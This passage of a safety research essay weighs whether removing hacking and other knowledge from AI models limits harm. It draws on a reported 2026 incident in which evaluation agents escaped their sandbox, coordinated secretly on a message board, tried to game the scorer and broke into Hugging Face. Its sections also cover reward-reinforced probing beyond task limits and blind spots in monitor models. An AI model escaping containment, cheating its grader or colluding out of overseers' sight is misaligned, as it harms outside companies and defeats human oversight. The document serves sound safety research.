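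Lee and colleagues list knowledge that developers might remove from a model, including how they control AI systems and secure data centres, how the model could copy its weights elsewhere or modify itself, and even the fact that it is an AI. More tentatively, they suggest that unlearning could weaken a model's hacking skills or make its lies less convincing.

Some of this knowledge is not in public text. A developer can keep its own security documents out of the training data and restrict which files a model may open, so it needs access control more than removal. Restricting access is harder when the model maintains the developer's software, because that work involves reading about the security arrangements.

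Published research on overseeing AI is a better target for a filter because the literature is fairly small and recognisable. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching. Barez and colleagues add that removing a model's knowledge of its own situation could be used as a diagnostic tool. For example, if a model behaved worse once it no longer knew how people test it, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on that knowledge.

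However, such a model would be less useful for safety research. O'Brien has already had a mild version of this problem with Anthropic's Fable. The model could run and monitor his training experiments, but its guardrails flagged requests to make his computing infrastructure much more efficient. A model with those skills removed would be no more useful to him.

O'Brien also wanted to remove offensive hacking skills while keeping ordinary software engineering. Many proposals for controlling untrustworthy models rely on computer security, so he expected a model with little hacking knowledge to be easier to control. He thought separating the two skills might be difficult, but he had thought the same about biology before his filtering study. Another participant in the discussion wanted to filter out all programming to reduce the risk of escape, but doubted that any company would agree, because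 coding is one of the main commercial reasons to build these models.

### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident drew on

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case that tests these proposals. In July 2026, agents in an internal hacking evaluation got out of their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. Both ran without many of the safeguards OpenAI applies for customers.

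*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI and focused on the week of the attack.

The table lists the main abilities involved. The last column is a judgement about what a developer could remove, because nobody has tried to remove any of these abilities from these models.

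| Ability | Use in the incident | Ordinary use | Prospects for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Leaving the sandbox and entering Hugging Face's systems | Testing and repairing software | Partial, because much of the skill overlaps with programming |
| Searching and reading | Finding the evaluation's published paper and code, and exposed login details | Research and debugging | Poor |
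| Persistence | Continuing with tasks that appeared impossible | Long projects | Poor |
| Communication and delegation | Sharing discoveries and dividing the work | Teams of agents | Poor for the skill, though developers can restrict the channels |
| Reasoning about how others will judge the work | Looking for ways to satisfy the automated scorer | Meeting a customer's requirements | Poor |

In its technical report, OpenAI calls persistence crucial for solving complex tasks and acknowledges that developers often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training. The company trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an approved tool, and believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of this training. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent that coordinated much of the work sent roughly a tenth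 of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. A company that sells agents for large projects would want them to be able to coordinate other agents.

Hacking is therefore the most plausible capability to remove, but the agents began misbehaving without it. In May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking whether another agent had it. Such notes grew into the first message board, which the agents built with login details OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any security flaw. Agents needed hacking skill later, when they crossed from one protected system into another. Thoroughly removing that skill would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but not the attempts to cheat or the unauthorised communication.

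Partial removal might have achieved much less, because only one agent had to make each discovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack needs three discoveries, that each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of making any given one, and that the agents share whatever they find. The chance that somebody makes a particular discovery is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%,

and the chance that the group makes all three is about 99.7%. If removal halves each agent's chance to 0.5%, the group still succeeds 91% of the time. If removal cuts it to 0.1%, the group succeeds only 13% of the time. These figures assume that the agents' attempts are independent, which exaggerates the advantage of numbers, since copies of one model often fail in the same way. Even so, a filter that noticeably weakens a single agent may hardly weaken a large group, while a much stronger filter could stop the group.

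OpenAI also had a reason to keep hacking skills in these models, because the evaluation was meant to measure how well they could hack. A developer that removes hacking skills from every model it deploys may still want an unrestricted model for such tests, and will have to contain it.

### Whether ignorance limits the damage

The incident casts some doubt on the idea that a model's knowledge limits the damage it can do. The agents' task was to exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Many had already worked out the right text by cheating, but after reading the evaluation's public paper and code, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's own version did not check this. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

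The agents' ignorance led them to waste effort, since OpenAI reports that the attack did not improve their scores. But their ignorance also gave them a reason to break into another company's systems. Withholding a fact may make a model less effective at pursuing a bad aim but more destructive when it looks for the fact, especially if it has the skills to search widely.

Lee and colleagues expected that having to search for missing knowledge would make a model easier to catch. The agents left plenty of evidence in their messages and written reasoning, but nobody at OpenAI connected it with Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the intrusion there had ended. The advantage therefore depends on someone looking at the evidence in time.

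### How a removed ability could return

A model can also acquire missing skills while it works. Barez and colleagues warn that tests run right after unlearning are weak evidence of whether a model will gradually rebuild a capability during continued use. On the message board, for example, agents could read about techniques that others had discovered, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits used against Hugging Face. Sol was already a strong model, so its success does not show what a filtered model could have done with the same notes. Still, a developer that removes hacking skills from one model would have to consider which other models that model can communicate with.

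A model can also regain removed capabilities through reinforcement learning. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside the limits of their tasks. Some of these attempts earned rewards, which made the behaviour more likely. The review didn't measure how skilled the agents became at this, but practice probably improved their skill.

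Some of the tasks were not hacking exercises. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, and in another, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social network. Both agents found unintended ways through the surrounding software. A developer that filters hacking tasks out of reinforcement learning, as Moonshot did, could therefore miss some of the tasks that teach hacking. It would also need to check how agents succeeded at ordinary tasks and stop rewarding unintended methods.

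O'Brien points out that, without filtering, future models will learn from detailed analyses of the attack, though he considers it unclear how much this would help a misaligned model. The original analyses are easy to identify and exclude from training data, but news articles, discussions and security advice will repeat much of their content. Agents with a search tool could also still find the original analyses. Keeping them unpublished would deprive defenders of that information.

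### Changing what a model tends to do

Removing every account of AI systems behaving badly might also affect a model's behaviour, if models imitate the descriptions of AI in their training data. Tice and colleagues, including O'Brien, tested this. They used models of the same size as those in the biology-filtering experiment and trained them on about as much text.

One model was trained on unfiltered text. A second was trained on text filtered with a list of search terms to remove most discussion of AI, which deleted about 9% of the pretraining documents. Two more were trained on unfiltered text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One of these models got documents in which AI systems chose harmful actions in difficult situations, and the other got documents in which they chose well.

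The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of imagined situations, such as one where it could secretly make its successor loyal to itself. Each question offered one aligned and one misaligned action, so choosing at random would give a misalignment rate of 50%. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first column of results but not the second.

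| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering alone improved results on the first set of questions by 14 percentage points, but adding good examples to the data helped far more. Once those examples were included, filtering added almost nothing.

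Tice and colleagues suggest that the aligned examples worked better because they often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. The filtered model had seen hardly any AI facing such a choice, so it probably knew little about the considerations involved. The benefit of the aligned examples also lasted through later training. After all the models had gone through the same fine-tuning and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on aligned examples.

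These results measure how often a model chooses the aligned answer. A model that chooses it more often may be just as able to carry out the misaligned one, and the questions required neither tools nor long plans. The results therefore don't show that filtering limits the damage a model could do if it chose badly.

The July incident shows the same distinction. Some agents read the message board, wrote in their reasoning that the hacking was unethical and declined to take part, while others with the same weights joined in. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions it uses for customers could reduce the models' propensity to compromise systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100, even though the models kept their hacking ability.

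A hundredfold reduction is more than any removal method has achieved on a comparable measure, but it depends on the model following instructions. Developers worry most about a model that behaves well in tests but differently elsewhere, and a low rate in a test is weak reassurance about such a model. Removal offers stronger reassurance if retraining tests confirm that the capability is hard to recover.

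### When removal interferes with other safeguards

Removal can also make other safeguards less effective. Barez and colleagues fear that a model that has lost one route to a chemical or biological weapon may find another. If it does, the new route may be harder to detect, and a classifier designed around the familiar one could miss it.

Removal can create blind spots, which could be serious when one model supervises another. OpenAI, for example, offers a system in which a second model reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. If hacking knowledge had been removed from both models, the reviewer might not recognise an attack. A developer could leave the knowledge in the reviewer and give it no tools, but would then have to maintain two versions of the model and make sure the reviewer's explanations did not pass that knowledge to the agent.

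If a developer removes more knowledge after every incident, the loss of useful ability builds up, because each round of unlearning starts from a model that earlier rounds have already damaged. Barez and colleagues compare choosing what to unlearn with designing a reward, which usually takes several attempts because models find unexpected ways around the first. They also doubt that targeted removal can correct a model's values, because those depend on its knowledge as a whole.

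The July evidence suggests that if removal makes a model worse at its job, the model may try to break the rules more often, because it will meet more tasks it cannot do. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents were most likely to look for forbidden methods when they could not succeed by permitted ones. This risk is speculative, and a model that had lost its hacking skill would also be less able to succeed if it tried. A developer could reduce the risk by training models to stop and report an impossible task, which is part of OpenAI's response.

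### Compared with alignment training, containment and monitoring

OpenAI's plan after the incident is to strengthen containment, increase monitoring, do more alignment training and respond to incidents faster. It does not include removing hacking ability. The only data it would filter is synthetic training data that might teach misaligned behaviour.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, although OpenAI had improved its methods using what it learned from this case. Alerts also help only if staff act on them. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access. A month later, staff traced a security alert to the hacking evaluation, and the on-call responders advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

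Removal works even when nobody responds to a model's misbehavior. It would add the most where a model must defeat technical barriers to do harm and the developer does not need it to have the skills to defeat them. It would add little against a model that misuses access its job requires. For instance, an agent with permission to edit a company's software can damage it without hacking anything. Monitoring and narrower permissions matter more for such a model, because removing the relevant skill would mean removing its ability to program.

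Nobody appears to have measured how much removal reduces the harm from a misaligned model. Experiments on filtering and unlearning have measured what models know and how quickly they relearn what was removed. Tice and colleagues measured which actions models choose. The Hugging Face incident had no filtered model for comparison.

A direct experiment would need two otherwise similar models, one with the capability and one without. Researchers could give both the same harmful aim in a sealed environment, with monitoring on in some runs and off in others. They would record how much damage each model did and how much of its legitimate work it completed. Both models would need to be able to carry out long tasks with tools. The models in Tice and colleagues' study could not do this, even though each took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train.
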